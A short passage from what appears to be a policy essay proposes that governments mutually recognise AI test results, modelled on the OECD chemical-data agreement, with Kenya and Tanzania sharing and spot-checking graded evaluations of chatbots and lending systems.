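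Mutual arrangements offer better protection than one-way reliance. Seven countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and South Africa, participate fully in the chemical agreement, so OECD members must accept data from their laboratories too. To join, they had to adopt the OECD's methods and quality rules. AI has no such agreement yet, but two ministries could start with a small one. Kenya could test health chatbots in Kiswahili and share the graded replies with Tanzania, which could test lending systems in return. Each would regrade a sample of the other's results before using them.
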